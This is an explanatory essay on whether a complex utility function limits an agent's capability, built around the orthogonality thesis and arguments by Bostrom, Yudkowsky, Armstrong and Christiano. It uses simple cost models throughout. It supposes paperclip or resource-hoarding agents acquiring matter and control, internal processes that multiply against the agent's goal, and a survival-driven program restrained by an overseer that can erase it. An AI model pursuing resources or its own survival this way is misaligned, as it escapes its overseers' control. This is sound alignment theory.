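# Does the complexity of an agent's utility function limit its intelligence?

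## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

In decision theory and much of artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses among actions according to how much it prefers their likely results. Theorists usually write those preferences as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Textbook models ignore the computation needed to apply this rule. A physical agent has to do that computation with limited memory and time, and some rules require far more of it than others. The question is whether this requirement limits how capable the agent can be, which makes it a question about bounded rationality, the study of choice under limited computation. It also bears on an older dispute over whether a highly intelligent machine could have just any goal.

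Suppose two agents have the same processor, memory and observations of the world. One prefers whichever future contains more paperclips. The other must judge how well the lives in a possible future go, which means looking at what happens to each person and weighing health against freedom, or one person's gain against another's loss. The time the second agent spends on these judgments is not available for predicting what will happen next. The question is whether this must make it less capable than the first.

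The paperclip counter is a common example in this literature. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, discussed it alongside a machine that counts the grains of sand on Boracay and another that calculates decimals of pi indefinitely. He remarked that such machines would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That remark is about the designers' work, whereas the question here is how much computation the agent itself needs to apply its goal each time it makes a decision. People might struggle for decades to state a goal correctly and then find that the agent needs little computation to apply it.

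### Goals, agents and intelligence

In the standard model, an agent with utility function $U$ picks the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

where $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent takes action $a$. The agent multiplies the score of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total.

An outcome here is a state of the world, such as a future containing a certain number of paperclips. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) likewise considers a goal system that assigns value to states of affairs, and sets aside today's reinforcement learning agents, which only maximise a reward signal. Scoring an outcome is much harder for an agent that cares about the world, which must work out what the world contains, than for one that cares only about its reward signal,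 which can read off a number.

A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake, and the utility function represents it. An instrumental goal is something the agent pursues only because it helps with a final goal. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of driving to the supermarket for chocolate, which people do not usually do if they know the chocolate is gone. The paperclip agent would likewise mine ore, build factories and study metallurgy without valuing any of these in themselves, so an agent with a simple final goal can have a very complicated set of instrumental ones. The question in this report concerns only the complexity of the final goal.

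The formula suggests an agent with a separate component labelled $U$, which only some designs have. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, calls such a utility function prescriptive, because the programmers write it into the machine's program. He contrasts it with a descriptive utility function, which an observer writes down afterwards to summarise the preferences of a system that works in some other way. His examples of agents that need not contain a clear and separate utility function are neural networks, evolved programs and human beings. We can easily measure the computation a prescriptive function takes by timing it. With a descriptive function, the computation is spread through the whole system, and it is not obvious that anyone could measure it, or even that there is a definite amount to measure.

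A bounded agent has finite time, memory and computing speed, as does every agent that could physically exist. Idealised agents such as AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect reward-maximiser that no computer could run, are unbounded. Armstrong points out that AIXI and its relatives work for any reward signal. A goal that requires a lot of computation does not limit an agent with unlimited computation, so the question arises only for bounded agents.

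Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", regardless of whether the ends are worthwhile. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about future suffering that falls on any day except a Tuesday. Bostrom allows that this man may be irrational, but says he could still plan flawlessly. Armstrong prefers to speak of efficiency, the ability to solve problems with limited knowledge and resources.

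To compare the capability of agents with different goals fairly, we have to test them on work that both need done, such as forecasting, engineering, or acquiring energy and materials. Success at their own goals is a poor measure, because an agent that wanted the sun to rise tomorrow would succeed without doing anything. The second agent is less capable if, on equal hardware, it does this shared work worse than the paperclip counter.

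### Four meanings of "complexity"

When people say that one goal is more complex than another, they may mean any of four quantities, each of which appears in the formula above.

Description length is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes $U$. A rule for counting paperclips is short, while a table of arbitrary scores for a billion outcomes is very long. Armstrong's extreme example is a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe.

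Evaluation compute is the computing time and memory an agent needs to work out $U(o)$ for one outcome, given a full description of that outcome. Armstrong imagines an agent that needs twenty years each time it checks what its goal is. A utility function with a long description can still be quick to evaluate, and one with a short description can be slow. The billion-entry table is long, but scoring an outcome with it takes a single look-up. The rule "score 1 if White can force a win from this chess position, otherwise 0" fits on a page of code, but for most positions the obvious program for it would run longer than anyone could wait.

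Prediction difficulty is the amount of computation needed to forecast an outcome in enough detail to score it. Most of that computation goes into estimating the term $P(o \mid a)$. For example, an agent that wants rain in Lisbon on a certain day next year can score any outcome by reading one rain gauge, but no forecaster can say today what the gauge will show.

Search difficulty is the computation needed to find an action or policy whose outcome scores highly, the step written as "arg max". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, gives an example in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site for that field. It uses SHA-512, a standard function that scrambles any data into a string of 512 bits. He imagines an agent that wants the scrambled version of the quantum state of the universe to be zero as often as possible, and observes that nobody would know how to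 bring this about, even for a fortune. Prediction would also take an enormous amount of computation here, since the goal involves the state of every particle. A simpler goal, finding a computer file that SHA-512 turns into all zeros, isolates the search difficulty. This goal takes one line to state, and checking a file of ordinary size takes a fraction of a second, but with no known shortcut the agent would have to try about $2^{512}$ files.

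Description length and the computation needed for evaluation depend only on the utility function. The computation needed for prediction and the difficulty of search also depend on the agent's world and available actions, so the same goal can be easy in one setting and hopeless in another. The agent that judges lives clearly has a longer rule than the paperclip agent, and the obvious ways of applying that rule take longer too. It also seems to need more detailed predictions of people's circumstances and perhaps their minds. It is much less clear whether good futures are harder to find than futures full of paperclips. An argument that establishes a difference on one of these measures may establish nothing about the others.

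### The orthogonality thesis and what it leaves out

Bostrom's paper named the orthogonality thesis, the idea that goals and intelligence are independent, and gave it its usual wording: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Bostrom takes this to mean that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. The thesis is about which agents are logically possible. Bostrom notes separately that it does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligent machine a chosen goal.

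Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. On the weak form, some possible agent pursues the goal of making paperclips, because that goal is tractable. But the agent might be slow or defective in ways it would not be with a different goal. On the strong form, the agent need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient, because "the agent is as tractable as the goal".

He explains the strong form with a thought experiment. Suppose aliens credibly offer people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they make. People could start answering two factual questions without any special intellectual trouble: how many paperclips a given policy would produce, and how to find a policy that produces many. Under strong orthogonality, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as an equally able agent that makes them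 for the pay. A handicap that comes from the wanting itself would refute the claim, for instance if an agent could go on wanting paperclips only by failing to notice how pointless they are.

Yudkowsky limits the tractability of the goal to the problem of computing external actions that achieve external ends. If it were especially hard for an agent to make sure that it *went on* pursuing paperclips, or to design a successor that would, he would count that difficulty as evidence against the thesis. He also does not claim that every architecture can take every goal. The thesis requires only that some suitable design exist, so it is compatible with the fact that AIXI-tl, a computable variant of AIXI, can only care about direct functions of its sensory data.

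The exemption for the goal's own tractability greatly narrows strong orthogonality. The payment test compares an agent that wants $U$ with an agent hired to bring about $U$, and both have to predict, score and search for the same thing. If judging lives takes up a third of the computer, it does so for both agents, and strong orthogonality still holds. The two agents at the start of this section have *different* goals, and strong orthogonality implies nothing about how their abilities compare. Someone could accept it completely and still believe that complex goals use a crippling share of an agent's resources, or almost none.

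Armstrong openly makes a similar exemption. He writes that the thesis is false if taken literally, and he defends a restricted version that covers only goals "of feasible complexity". His examples of excluded goals are the five-planet goal and the twenty-year goal. These are so extreme that hardly anyone would object to excluding them, but they leave open a wide range of goals that are complex enough to hinder the agent without crippling it.

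### The converse claim

It is widely accepted that low intelligence can limit the complexity of an agent's goals, which is the reverse of the limit in question. Bostrom allows that a very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, because these would require a lot of memory. He adds that an agent may only count as having a set of motivations if they are functionally integrated with its decision-making. For example, storing a treatise on ethics in a thermostat would not give it ethical goals. This integration would require processing power and perhaps intelligence.

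This caveat means that a complex goal needs a machine of at least a certain size. The question about the two agents is whether a complex goal also limits, or at least reduces, the intelligence of a machine that is already large enough. Suppose a utility function takes up one gigabyte. A machine with half a gigabyte of memory cannot hold it. A machine with two gigabytes can, but uses half its memory to do so, while a machine with a thousand gigabytes uses only a thousandth. An agent's overhead is the share of its resources that it uses because its goal is complex rather than simple. In this example, the overhead shrinks as the machine grows. The share of computation used to evaluate outcomes need not shrink in the same way, since an agent that considers more plans may have more outcomes to score.

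Bostrom calls his constraints weak. Cannon (2012), in *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?*, a reply published the same month, counts three of them and finds that at least two seem strong. Bostrom himself lists resource demands among the reasons an agent might have for changing its own goals. If part of a utility function takes a lot of storage or processing and will hardly ever affect a decision, the agent has an instrumental reason to discard it.

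### Three positions

The first position is that a complex goal reduces an agent's capability, because computation spent on scoring outcomes can't be used for predicting and planning. The second is that this reduction is negligible, because nearly all of a competent agent's thinking goes into work that any ambitious goal would require. Yudkowsky defends a view of this kind in Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*. The third is that goals and intelligence are not separable in a bounded agent, so there is no self-contained goal whose use of computation could be counted separately.

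The first two positions disagree about how often an agent has to evaluate its utility function in full. An agent that does so for every candidate plan needs much more computation than one that can mostly rely on a proxy, a substitute score that takes less computation. A chess program, for example, counts pieces instead of following every line to checkmate. How much the utility function's complexity limits the agent then depends largely on how far the agent can trust the proxy, and on whether the computational overhead shrinks or persists as agents become more powerful.

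Defenders of the third position doubt that one can change an agent's goal while holding its intelligence fixed, which the other two positions take for granted. *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes two senses in which this might be possible. Orthogonality in design means that someone could build a system for any goal, and orthogonality at runtime means that a single working system could switch between arbitrary goals. Planning programs that keep their model of the world separate from their planner and their measure of success are orthogonal at runtime by construction. It is an open question how many capable agents are built this way, and a lack of runtime orthogonality would not by itself refute a thesis about design.

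Alignment researchers also disagree about how small a loss of efficiency has to be before it stops counting. Yudkowsky supposes, for the sake of argument, that checking plans against a rich conception of human flourishing adds 5% to the computation an agent needs, and he sees no obstacle to a competent agent that does the extra computation. In the comments on the Arbital entry, he proposed a standard to Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher: the thesis holds if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equivalent resources, and about equal to it in technology. Christiano replied that he had assumed 95% would not be enough. He had been thinking of efficiency that approaches 100% as the system grows more sophisticated, so a permanent 5% overhead would fail his standard.

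## The case that a more complex goal makes an agent less capable

Circumstances can change while an agent thinks, so of two agents that reason equally well, the faster one usually does better. If a more complex utility function takes longer to apply, the agent must either decide later or consider less before deciding.

The extra time a slow scoring rule adds to a decision depends on how precise the answer has to be. An action's expected utility is a sum over every possible outcome, and no physical agent can finish that sum for a real decision, so it has to use an estimate, which it could keep improving more or less forever. Suppose it imagines possible futures at random, scores each one and takes the average. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of futures, so to make its estimate ten times as precise, the agent has to apply its slow scoring rule to a hundred times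 as many futures.

Small decisions can require great precision. Suppose the agent that judges lives adds up the welfare of all eight billion people, and has to choose between two bus timetables for a town of 2,000. The two totals differ in at most one term in four million. If the agent estimates each total separately, its errors have to be smaller than the difference between them. It can avoid most of this work by comparing only the lives that the timetable affects, but that is harder if it also cares about equality across the whole population, because one person's gain then changes how much everyone else's position counts.

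A programmer might answer that utility functions are simple and that this worry is premature optimisation, the mistake of speeding up part of a program before measuring whether it is slow. A chess program that counts pieces rates each position quickly, and takes time mainly because it has so many positions to rate. On this view, designers should write the utility function plainly, time the finished agent, and look for shortcuts only if scoring takes a large share of the running time.

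The two sides are partly talking about different quantities. Expected utility, the score of an *action*, takes a lot of computation because it includes all the forecasting, whether the goal is paperclips or human welfare. The score of a single described *outcome*, $U(o)$, may take very little. To establish that complex goals reduce capability, one has to show that they need more computation than simple goals do, in scoring or somewhere else.

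One could also try to remove the forecasting problem by having the agent predict only its own future perceptions and score how happy they would make it. This replaces a goal about the world with a goal about the agent's experience. It may also save little forecasting, since an agent has to predict the news to predict what it will read in tomorrow's newspaper.

### How many options the agent can compare

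A small model shows how large the loss could be. Suppose an agent has $B = 10^9$ steps of computation for each decision. For each option, it spends $p$ steps predicting the outcome and $s$ steps scoring it, and at the end it takes the option with the highest score. The number of options it can compare is

$$n = \frac{B}{p+s}$$

An agent that spends 900 steps predicting the outcome of each option and 100 steps scoring it can compare a million options in a billion steps. If a more complex goal raises the scoring to 9,100 steps per option, the agent can compare only 100,000 options in the same number of steps.

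A fair comparison gives both agents the same kind of decision, such as which of many possible power stations to build, and the same spread of values across the designs. Suppose each value is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected value of the best of $n$ draws grows very slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ for large $n$. It is about 4.9 for a million draws and about 4.4 for 100,000.

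| Change to the goal | Steps to predict | Steps to score | Options compared | Expected best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (simple goal) | 900 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 4.86 |
| Scoring takes twice as long | 900 | 200 | 909,000 | 4.84 |
| Prediction takes twice as long | 1,800 | 100 | 526,000 | 4.73 |
| Scoring takes 91 times as long | 900 | 9,100 | 100,000 | 4.38 |

Doubling the scoring steps loses only 9% of the options, because prediction was already taking most of the time. If the scoring steps rise from $s$ to $s'$, the share of options lost is

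$$\frac{s'-s}{p+s'}$$

which is also the agent's overhead. It is 9% in the second row and 90% in the last. So within this model, a complex goal does serious damage only if scoring takes at least as long as prediction, or if the goal makes prediction slower as well.

Even the 90% overhead lowers the expected best option by only about half a standard deviation, but the agent would need ten times the hardware to make up the difference. Giving both agents more hardware would not change this ratio, since $B$ cancels out when we divide one agent's $n$ by the other's. By that measure, the agent would still fall short of Christiano's standard of efficiency that approaches 100%. The gap in the quality of the best option would narrow slowly, from 0.48 standard deviations to about 0.33 if both agents had a million times more computation.

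The loss also looks small because the bell curve contains almost no options far better than the rest. Inventions and business ventures may include more such options. Suppose instead that values follow a Pareto distribution in which one option in a hundred is at least ten times as good as the worst, and one in ten thousand is at least a hundred times as good. The expected best of a million options is then about 1,770 times the worst value, and the expected best of 100,000 is about 560 times. The agent with the complex goal therefore loses about two thirds of the value it could have had. Even under this distribution, doubling the scoring steps from 100 to 200 lowers the expected best by only about 5%.

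The step counts are invented, and several assumptions favour the case for a loss. The agent predicts and scores every option in full, even for a job that both agents share. An agent that stopped hopeless comparisons early, or rated power stations by a proxy such as their output, would avoid much of the loss. The example also assumes that the agent spends all its computation comparing options, whereas a real agent spends some of it on learning and thinking up options.

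Assuming that the draws are independent could overstate or understate how much an agent loses by making fewer evaluations. Real options resemble one another, so an agent that finds one good design learns where to look for others. This could let it do well with fewer evaluations, but it also means that each evaluation it gives up is a lost chance to learn. In step-by-step planning, an agent that makes fewer evaluations can't look as far ahead. With ten possible moves at every stage, a million evaluations cover all the sequences of six moves, while 100,000 cover only those of five.

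### More detailed forecasts

In the table, doubling prediction time hurts performance more than doubling scoring time, because prediction already takes more of the time. A complex goal may well slow prediction, because the agent has more to predict. An agent that only wants paperclips needs to know how much wire a steelworks will produce before deciding whether to build it, and can treat the nearby town as a supply of labour. An agent that cares how people's lives go also needs to know which families would move away, who would fall ill from the smoke, and whether those people had agreed to the risk.

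The computation needed for a prediction can grow much faster than its detail. Many simulations of air and water, for example, divide space into a three-dimensional grid. Halving the distance between grid points gives eight times as many points and usually requires time steps half as long, so the whole run takes about sixteen times the computation. If a complex goal increased prediction by the same factor for the agent in the model, each prediction would take 14,400 steps instead of 900. The agent could then compare only about 69,000 options, 93% fewer than before, even if scoring still took 100 steps.

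A complex goal probably slows an agent down more by making it forecast in greater detail than by making outcomes harder to score, since an outcome such as rain in Lisbon can be quick to score and still hard to forecast. This counts against complex goals only to the extent that an agent with a simple goal can do without the extra detail. A steelworks can close because of a strike or an election, and even an ambitious agent that only wants paperclips might have to model the townspeople quite closely to foresee either.

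### Goals that give a planner less to work with

A complex goal may also make search harder. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, compare planning agents that have an explicit goal, which a plan either satisfies or fails to satisfy, with agents that have an arbitrary utility function over the outcomes of plans. They observe that an explicit goal gives the planning problem a structure that researchers have designed planning methods to exploit. Choosing plans by an arbitrary utility function is more general but lacks this structure.

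For example, a robot that has to get a parcel into a certain room can reason backwards from that goal. It has to carry the parcel there, so it has to pick it up first. It can ignore actions that don't help, such as watering the plants. If the robot instead has to trade off speed, battery use, wear on the carpet and the mood of the people in the building, there may be no single condition to reason back from, and many more actions become relevant.

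Structure in a utility function can greatly reduce the number of evaluations an agent needs to find the best plan. Suppose a plan consists of 20 yes-or-no choices. If each choice adds to the total score separately, the agent can settle them one at a time, with 40 evaluations. If the value of every choice depends on all the others with no regular pattern, the agent may have to check all $2^{20}$ combinations, just over a million.

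Haddawy and Hanks also warn that strict goal satisfaction may be too restrictive a measure of good behaviour, so the easier problem is not always the one people want solved. Their contrast also differs from the one between short and long utility functions. A function with thousands of terms that simply add up is long but has plenty of structure, while a short rule can have almost none, as the SHA-512 example showed. This argument applies to human values only if the things people care about interact in ways that stop a planner from dealing with them separately. Some probably do, since the value of free time depends on health and company, but this doesn't mean that everything interacts with everything else.

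### Christiano's arguments for an overhead

The losses described so far come from applying the goal to particular decisions. In his comments on Arbital, Christiano suggests that organising a large system around a goal may also make it less capable. He gives three examples of how orthogonality could fail, without claiming that any of them is true.

One of Christiano's arguments concerns what he calls medium-level behaviour. An agent's smallest operations, such as adding two numbers, can be the same whatever its goal, while its overall plan depends on that goal. He suggests that behaviour at some level in between has to reflect something about the goal, because generic activity can't be directed towards an arbitrary end. A company's payroll clerk can work without knowing what the company makes, but the person who decides which product fault to fix first needs to know. For orthogonality to hold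 literally, he thinks, an agent would almost have to contain arbitrarily large computations that are mostly independent of its goal. If it can't contain them, a system with a more complex goal has to do "at least slightly more work".

He illustrates this with a system that devotes 0.0000001%, or one part in a billion, of its storage and internal communication to the content of its goal. If the system had $10^{15}$ bits of storage, about 125 terabytes, the goal would take up a million bits, roughly 20,000 words of plain text. If those bits were spread evenly, a component with less than a billion bits of storage would contain, on average, less than one bit about the goal, too little to settle a single yes-or-no question. This is why Christiano says such a figure sets a lower bound on the scale at which the goal can inform behaviour.

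With these numbers, the overhead could be negligible or crippling, depending on how many components need a copy of the goal. Suppose the system has a million components of a billion bits each. A single central copy of a million-bit goal would take up one billionth of the storage, while a copy in every component would take up 0.1%. If the goal were a thousand times longer, a central copy would still take up only 0.0001%, but a copy in every component would fill all the storage. A sensible design would give each component only the part of the goal that affects its work. Christiano does not estimate how large that part would be, so his argument supports the claim that a complex goal creates some extra work, but doesn't show that it creates a lot.

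He also raises an objection to his own argument. An agent could have an arbitrarily complex goal and represent it indirectly, for instance by wanting whatever is written in a certain envelope. Each component would then need to store only a short pointer to the envelope. He replies that some loss could remain if even the simplest pointers are longer than the simplest goals. If a pointer takes 200 bits and the simplest goal takes 50, the extra 150 bits in each of a million components come to 0.000015% of the storage. That loss would be too small to notice in practice, although the share would not shrink if the system grew by adding more components of the same size.

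The pointer saves storage, but it may not save time. A component whose decision depends on the envelope's contents still has to look them up or get them from another part of the system, and then work out what they imply. If this happens often, communication and evaluation use up the computation that the pointer seemed to save.

Christiano also raises the possibility that a core feature of some useful algorithms is what he and Yudkowsky call sensory optimisation, in which a system pursues something defined by its own inputs, like a reward signal. Making such an algorithm pursue something in the outside world might then take a constant fraction of the agent's resources, for example to check that a camera image of paperclips comes from real paperclips. This would be worse than taking a fixed amount of storage, which matters less as the agent grows. If the fraction were 10%, the agent in the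 model would compare 900,000 options instead of a million.

The remaining possibility is that systems which only want to reproduce and expand their influence have a fundamental advantage. Christiano imagines a powerful agent with many varied internal processes, some of which become good at multiplying themselves rather than at serving the agent's overall goal. The agent must constantly work to restrain them. He allows that any agent may need to do this to behave competently at all. But an agent with suitably simple values might spend less effort on it and let competitive pressure change its internal character. If it only wants something like itself to spread, it may not care much which of its processes win.

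These last two arguments favour a few special goals over almost all others, rather than simple goals over complex ones. A paperclip maximiser has a very simple goal, but like an agent with a complex goal, it cares about something outside its own inputs and has to stop its processes from multiplying at the expense of that goal. Complex goals might still suffer more, because it is harder to check whether people are really flourishing than whether a paperclip is real. Christiano says that when he imagines orthogonality failing, it seems much more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips.

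Christiano does not claim that the loss is large. Yudkowsky was 99% confident in orthogonality, and Christiano thought this far too high even if an agent with the goal in question only had to be 50% as efficient as its rivals. By that lower standard, though, he would still call the thesis at least "very likely". He considered his examples less important than the general point that nobody really understands how such systems would work. He also warned that it is easy to make a sloppy case that one approach to AI is 10% as effective as another when the true figure is 0.0001%. The model's figure of 100 steps for scoring calls for the same caution, because nobody has measured it for an agent that pursues anything like human values.

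## The case that the goal adds almost nothing to the cost of competence

The agent choosing between power stations predicted and scored every option in full. Yudkowsky thinks competent agents don't work that way. He argues that an agent that can already work out how to produce an outcome needs nothing extra to want it, and that an agent seldom has to consult its final goal while it works. The first claim could be true even if the goal took up most of the computer, so his case also depends on the second.

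### From working for pay to wanting

Yudkowsky's argument for strong orthogonality, in Arbital's entry on the thesis, starts from the aliens who pay for paperclips. People who accepted the offer would still remember to harvest and eat food, so they could make paperclips their top priority while planning sensibly about everything else.

Which policy produces the most paperclips is a matter of fact. The number of paperclips a factory will make next year doesn't depend on who is asking or what answer they hope for. Yudkowsky connects this to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who noticed that statements about what is the case don't seem to imply, on their own, anything about what ought to be. An agent can therefore forecast paperclip production without deciding whether paperclips are worth having.

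The last step removes the payment. A machine could run the procedure that the paid workers use to find the best policy, and then carry out that policy. It would act just like an agent that wants paperclips, and it would need no ability that the workers lacked. It could also skip some of their work, such as keeping accounts with the aliens. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent that wants the outcome can be at least as good at producing it as the paid workers are. The argument doesn't cover the SHA-512 goal, because nobody could find a good policy for it, however much they were paid.

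Yudkowsky denies that this argument would also show that an equally capable mind could believe that 2 + 2 = 5. He reasons that an agent that wants paperclips has as much use for good science as any other agent, but an agent with false arithmetic would do bad science whatever it wanted.

Yudkowsky acknowledges a gap in the argument. An efficient agent has to choose which experiments to run and which questions to spend computing time on, and that choice depends on what it wants. He fills the gap with instrumental convergence, Bostrom's thesis that some things, such as resources and better technology, are useful for almost any final goal. For example, a paperclip agent with no curiosity would still have a reason to study electromagnetism if doing so would eventually lead to more paperclips. Anyone who can see that it would has found a better policy for making paperclips, and an agent at least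 as intelligent would find it too.

This argument works well for physics and engineering, but less well for knowledge that only some goals require. An agent that judges lives has to learn what makes a life go well, perhaps in far more depth than it would need to run a steelworks, and this leaves it less time to learn other things.

One sceptic objected in the comments that the argument is about how hard it is to accomplish a goal, when the dispute is about how hard it is to hold one. The objection is partly right, because the paid workers never have to keep the goal unchanged while rewriting their own minds, as a self-improving machine might have to. But they do have to remember the goal and check their plans against it, so the comparison includes those parts of holding a goal.

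### The chain from paperclips to a controller

Yudkowsky compares agents with different goals by looking at how an agent breaks a large plan into small ones. Arbital's entry on instrumental goals answers the worry that an agent that wants resources for their own sake will always be better at getting them than one that wants them only to make paperclips. If that were true, the capable agents we met in practice would all want resources for their own sake.

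The paperclip agent has a utility function $U_0$ that counts paperclips. From this it derives the subgoal of controlling matter ($W_1$). To find matter it must explore the universe ($W_2$), and for that it must build interstellar probes ($W_3$). Much further down the chain, its subgoals are to gather the materials for a probe in one place ($W_{10}$), lay the next 20 sets of rails for a cart of titanium ($W_{20}$), and move the left controller upward ($W_{25}$). For simplicity, each goal in this chain has only one subgoal.

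An agent must pursue each subgoal without spoiling the goals above it. If it takes control of matter to make paperclips, for example, it must keep the matter in a form it can still turn into paperclips. Sealing the matter in a vault that nobody can ever open would technically achieve the subgoal, but the agent could never make paperclips from it.

The hoarder, whose final goal is to acquire and keep resources, needs almost the same chain. It too has to build probes, gather titanium and lay rails without blocking its own launch site. It already has to make about two dozen levels of planning fit together, so making paperclips the final goal adds just one more condition. Yudkowsky expects most of the thinking to go into questions both agents have to answer, such as how to build an interstellar probe at all. He adds that an agent that couldn't keep its small plans from conflicting with its large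 ones could not win a game of Go, or even walk across a room without tangling its limbs.

The agent also doesn't have to go back up the chain at every step. While it lays track, it can mostly ignore what the titanium is for, as long as its options are narrow. If it searches so widely that its options include building an independent superintelligence that just wants to lay train tracks, it has to check the distant consequences. Yudkowsky thinks the great majority of choices don't need this check.

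He supports this with a comparison to chess. A programmer could build a chess program out of competing parts, such as one that always protects the queen and another that always works to control the centre. Historically, this has not been the most efficient way to play. The best programs look for the move with the highest chance of winning, even if it gives up the queen. So an agent that keeps its subgoals subordinate to its final goal can do better than one that pursues them unconditionally.

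Chess is good evidence that agents should keep their subgoals subordinate, but not much evidence about complex final goals, because a program can recognise checkmate almost instantly. The contrast between paperclips and hoarding is limited in the same way, since both goals are simple and neither gives the agent a reason to care about the people who live beside the railway.

### How often the agent has to check

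Yudkowsky briefly considers a complex goal when he supposes, for illustration, that checking plans against human flourishing takes 5% more computation. An agent with this goal might build subagents to carry out parts of its plan. It could save the 5% by building subagents that only hoard resources, but they would be useless to it because they would never give the resources back.

In the power station example, 5% more computation per option would cut the number of options from a million to about 952,000. The expected value of the best option would fall by about 0.01 standard deviations under the bell curve, and by about 2.4% under the Pareto distribution. If 5% is roughly right, a complex goal hardly affects how well the agent does.

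Whether the figure is anywhere near 5% depends mainly on how often the agent has to check. Suppose an ordinary decision takes $p$ steps of planning, a check against the complex goal takes $c$ further steps, and a fraction $f$ of decisions need the check. If a check against a simple goal takes almost no time, the overhead is

$$\frac{fc}{p+fc}$$

Suppose planning takes 1,000 steps per decision and each check takes a million. If every goal in the chain had two subgoals instead of one, the 25 levels would contain about 67 million subgoals, but only about 2,000 would be in the first ten levels. An agent that checked only those 2,000 would need about 3% more computation. Checks would take up half of all its computation if one decision in a thousand needed one, and 99.9% if every decision did.

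So Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on quick scoring, as long as the agent can limit its checks to the top of the chain. This is easiest when different goals call for the same work. Smelting titanium, for example, is much the same whether the metal is for a paperclip factory or a hospital.

The final goal adds more work when it is sensitive to side effects. The paperclip agent can lay its rails along the shortest route, but the agent that judges lives has to consider who lives on that route, and perhaps whether moving the left controller upward would injure someone nearby. Human engineers handle many such concerns with general rules about noise, safety and compensation, so they don't have to reconsider what makes a life good each time they lay a metre of track. An agent could do the same where the rules are reliable. Christiano suggests that medium-level behaviour has to reflect the goal,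 which amounts to doubting how far an agent can rely on such rules.

### Goals that constrain every step

Yudkowsky's example of what the extra 5% might be needed for poses a difficulty for his argument. An agent that promotes flourishing might have to make sure that none of its computations are sentient, because simulating a person in great detail to predict their reaction might create a mind that could suffer. This requirement applies to the agent's thinking at every level of the chain, including the program that moves the controller.

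The agent could reduce the number of checks by approving each kind of program once. After establishing that the controller program was not sentient, it could run the program a billion times without checking again. It would still have to check each new kind of program, and a capable agent may write new ones all the time. There is no agreed test for sentience, so nobody can say how long a check would take.

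A ban like this can make the agent less accurate, in addition to taking time to check. If a detailed simulation is the most accurate way to forecast a negotiation, an agent forbidden to run it must use a less accurate forecast, even if it can identify the forbidden simulation instantly. The size of this loss depends on how good the permitted methods are, and a count of the steps spent on checking would not include it.

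The payment argument helps little here, because an agent that worked for pay under the same ban would have the same handicap. Yudkowsky also allows that orthogonality may fail for goals that require particular ways of thinking as well as particular results. A ban on sentient computations at least rules out some ways of thinking.

### What agents with unlimited computation can prove

Another argument for orthogonality uses mathematical descriptions of agents with enormous computing power. Arbital's entry points out that, for any given goal, we can write a formula for an agent larger than its environment that will optimise that goal. This refutes the claim that every possible mind must come to value its own survival, or all sapient life. But it can't show that two goals are equally efficient to pursue, because no finite amount of scoring would slow an agent with unlimited computation. Christiano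 considered this the only robust argument for orthogonality, but he still found it "a bit dicey" and said that it doesn't address efficiency.

AIXI is a particularly poor guide to the computation a goal needs. Armstrong stated in an early draft that AIXI works with any utility function. A commenter objected that it can only maximise a reward it receives through its senses, and the published paper refers to a reward signal instead. For AIXI to promote good lives, something outside it would have to judge those lives and send it a number. AIXI would have to predict those numbers, which it can do because its computation is unlimited, but it would never have to judge the lives as a separate task.

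Researchers have also tried to describe agents that need less computation. According to Arbital, the latest work as of early 2017 on agents that can design successors with the same goal required computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the propositions the agents considered. Yudkowsky challenges anyone who thinks all AIs will end up valuing sapient life to explain why researchers could make such a procedure efficient for that goal but never for making paperclips.

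His challenge is weaker against someone who expects only a difference in degree. If the running time grows as $2^{2^n}$, increasing $n$ by one squares the running time, so a goal that made the agent's propositions even slightly longer would slow the agent down enormously. A practical agent would have to avoid this kind of growth, and we can't tell from the impractical designs how much a longer goal would slow a practical agent down.

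### Armstrong's restriction to feasible goals

Armstrong argues that denying the orthogonality thesis requires extraordinarily strong claims. He imagines a super-agent with unlimited resources and some goal $G$, which sets out to design the most effective machine for achieving $G$ that could exist in our world. Anyone who says that no efficient agent could have this goal must believe that even this designer would fail, and that a highly motivated human society would fail too, even with a million years and huge resources.

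They are, but someone who worries about overhead doesn't have to make any of them. Such a person could believe that a complex goal takes up 30% of an agent's computation and still expect the super-agent to find every possible shortcut and produce the best machine for $G$. That machine might still be worse at metallurgy than the best paperclip machine on the same hardware.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes a similar criticism. Armstrong spends much of his paper attacking the view that all superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals, but critics of orthogonality don't need to claim that much. He also mentions a weaker view, that large categories of goals are out of reach for any superintelligence we design, and admits his argument has less force against it. Neither view is about how much efficiency an agent loses by having one goal rather than another.

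Armstrong's proposals for building agents with unusual goals are more relevant to the amount of computation. In one, he combines an intelligent program whose main goal is to survive with a second program that punishes or erases it if it fails to make progress towards $G$. The second program needn't be very intelligent, since it only has to check whether the goal is being met. Armstrong claims that combining programs in this way could produce an agent with any easily measurable goal. The number of paperclips is easy to measure, but how well people's lives are going may not be, and scoring a goal like that might take a lot of computation.

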